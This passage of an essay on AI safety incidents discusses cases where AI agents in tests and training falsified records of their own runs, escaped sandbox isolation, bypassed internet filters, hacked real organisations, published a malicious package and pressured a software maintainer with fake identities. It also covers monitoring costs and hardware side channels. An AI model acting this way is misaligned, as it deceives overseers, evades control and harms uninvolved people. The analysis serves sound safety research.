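Some of the agents also tampered with the records of their own runs. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made parts of the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the examples METR saw were small, but researchers rely on the transcript in such a study, so these agents had changed the evidence about their own behavior. When a fixed program records a model's activations, the model has no comparable way to edit the file.

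METR's findings have caveats. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

### Two tests that were already online

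The agents at OpenAI had to defeat the isolation around them. Anthropic's models didn't, because their test machines were online by mistake.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The models' task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, neither knew that the machines were connected to the internet.

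In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations, neither had noticed anything.

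In this case, the models' belief that they were in a test made the test more dangerous. They responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also realized that its target was real but continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

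Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a good estimate of how often a model would do such a thing. Four of the six were attempts at the same challenge, so the figure depends heavily on which environments were misconfigured.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would have access too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

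In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

The maintainer had nothing to do with the study. Researchers who read a model's output know where it came from and can decide how far to trust it. A model with a network connection can send text to strangers who don't know that a model wrote it or that they are part of a test.

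### Why tests can be riskier than ordinary use

None of these runs served customers, and OpenAI's prototype had no customers. The legal definitions that depend on release, or exempt evaluation, would exclude the runs. Filan's criterion includes them because their outputs were connected to something that could do harm, and Hugging Face did lose data as a result of OpenAI's activity.

Testing can even be riskier than ordinary use, because testers remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the harness and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's commercial programming tool. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests. Both companies have an interest in saying their products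 are safer than their experiments, but removing protections could easily make the experiments riskier.

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI disagree about how far to blame the models. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think their targets were simulated. OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. AISI cites its agents' persistence, tasks that were hard and sometimes wrongly set up, access to the open internet, and a lack of monitoring designed for the test.

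In all three cases, though, the model wrote commands, a program ran them, and there was a route to the outside world. A developer can't be sure that every route is closed, because the agents at OpenAI found one through a flaw that nobody knew about. It is easier to ensure that no program runs the commands. If a recording program has no step that executes the model's output, a flaw in a package store won't add one. The same weights might still produce an alarming plan, but it would only be recorded as numbers or text.

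These incidents are therefore weak evidence about the risk of recording activations on fixed text. None of the studies worked that way, so they provide no failure rate for it. The way the incidents happened suggests that the risk of a similar incident is very small when recording activations on fixed text. The same applies to swapping Texas for California in the activations and reading a single word, as in the Dallas study.

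An interpretability study can reintroduce the danger if it uses an agent as the investigator. Claude Opus 4.6 chose which lens readouts to examine in the study by Gurnee and colleagues. If such an investigator can also run code and reach a network, it needs the same isolation as an agent in a cybersecurity test, even if the model under study only processes old newspaper articles. Altered models, such as the version of Sonnet 4.5 that attempted blackmail, need similar care.

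### Pausing the tools

OpenAI made a similar distinction in its first response to the July break-in. It paused its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI reports that the incident didn't affect its products' availability, so customers could keep using deployed models while those research runs were paused.

OpenAI went further with the prototype, stopping all related training and inference (running a trained model) by 25 July. In effect, it treated any running of this one model as too risky. It later described moving the affected weights to restricted storage, which also guarded against someone copying them, something a ban on running the model wouldn't prevent.

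In August, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

On 20 September, another agent bypassed internet restrictions during training at OpenAI. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent was supposed to identify a person by searching a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filtering and used it to question an outside chatbot. The chatbot's first answer was "The capital of France is Paris." The agent then sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from its task.

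The answer about France was harmless, but the agent learned from it that the connection worked. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI had written a safety case for the run, which is an argument for why the run was safe, with its assumptions stated. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. OpenAI then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested its systems further.

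The wording leaves some doubt about whether "with tool-use" applies to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, a team could still record activations on fixed text. Otherwise, the team would have to stop if OpenAI counted that work as evaluation. A developer that wants interpretability research to continue during a pause should say which it means.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents over the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected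 to have to pause again as AI develops.

A safety case for recording activations could be much shorter than one for training an agent. The developer would need to show that no program executes the model's output, that the machines have no outside connection during the run, and that only a file of numbers leaves them. Engineers could check the first by reading the recording program. The case wouldn't cover what people do with the numbers afterwards.

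### The cost of isolation

A large model doesn't fit on one disconnected computer. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes two bytes, the weights alone take up 2 terabytes. The developer needs at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to hold them, and more for the activations. The chips have to exchange numbers throughout each forward pass, so the model itself runs over a network.

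That network usually serves many other research projects, which share storage and software. OpenAI had set up its package store partly as a precaution, so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public software sites. The agents then used it to get out. Giving each project its own copy of every service would remove some of these routes but add more machines to maintain and more settings to get wrong.

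OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and two independent layers of network controls. It says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and in August a significant number of projects were still waiting to move.

Monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing that OpenAI monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. A study that needed 1,000 hours on a set of chips would need about 200 more for the monitors. The first of these monitors read the model's activations at every token it samples, so interpretability tools now help guard the models that researchers study with them. (Investigating a failure is expensive too. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million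 and $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack.)

Outside collaborators are harder to accommodate. In the earlier example of 40 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the activations for a 1,000-token prompt take up about 328 megabytes. A million such prompts would produce 328 terabytes, which is a lot to send to a university. The university's researchers could work inside the developer's network instead, but they would need accounts and permissions, and both sides would need the same understanding of the arrangement, which Anthropic and Irregular lacked. METR's investigators avoided part of this problem by working at OpenAI's offices, which is reasonable for six days but difficult for a year's research.

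Isolation can also make a test less realistic. An agent that can't download ordinary tools may fail a task it could manage elsewhere, in which case the test underestimates its abilities. AISI plans to restrict its agents' internet access more finely while keeping the realism its tests need, and Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to balance isolation and realism.

Studies on fixed text largely avoid this problem, since old newspaper articles are just as realistic without a connection. A team can copy the weights, texts and software onto a closed cluster, disconnect it, record the activations and take out the results. This mainly slows the work down. A linguist who notices something odd about French proverbs halfway through can't install another analysis program or send a colleague the activations until the run is over. If she needs another session on the closed cluster for every new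 idea, she will try fewer of them.

### Effects through the hardware

Even without tools or a network, a running model uses electricity, warms its chips and produces faint radio emissions. Security researchers have written software that leaks data from disconnected computers by varying such emissions in a pattern that a nearby receiver can detect. They have also shown that reading parts of a memory chip very rapidly can change the data stored next to them, sometimes enough to break the separation between programs. And they have recovered information about neural networks by measuring the chips that run them.

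These are demonstrated effects, but in each case people designed the attack. It is conjecture that a trained network could do something similar just through its activations. In a simple recording program, the order of the operations and the places they use in memory are nearly the same for every input of the same length. The model changes the numbers, which can slightly alter how much power the chips use, but it can't decide to read one part of memory a million times. (A model that uses only some of its weights for each token has a little more influence, because its activations determine which weights those are.)

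To send a signal this way, the network would have to encode information in activations that produced a recognisable pattern of emissions, and somebody would have to be listening. Training on text prediction gives the network no feedback about its emissions, so it is hard to see how it would learn to do this. That doesn't prove it couldn't happen, and a developer with an extremely capable model might still prefer to run it in a shielded room.

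A model that can run its own code, however, can choose which parts of memory to read and how often, much as the researchers' software did. A sandbox for an agent therefore has to protect the hardware as well as the network.
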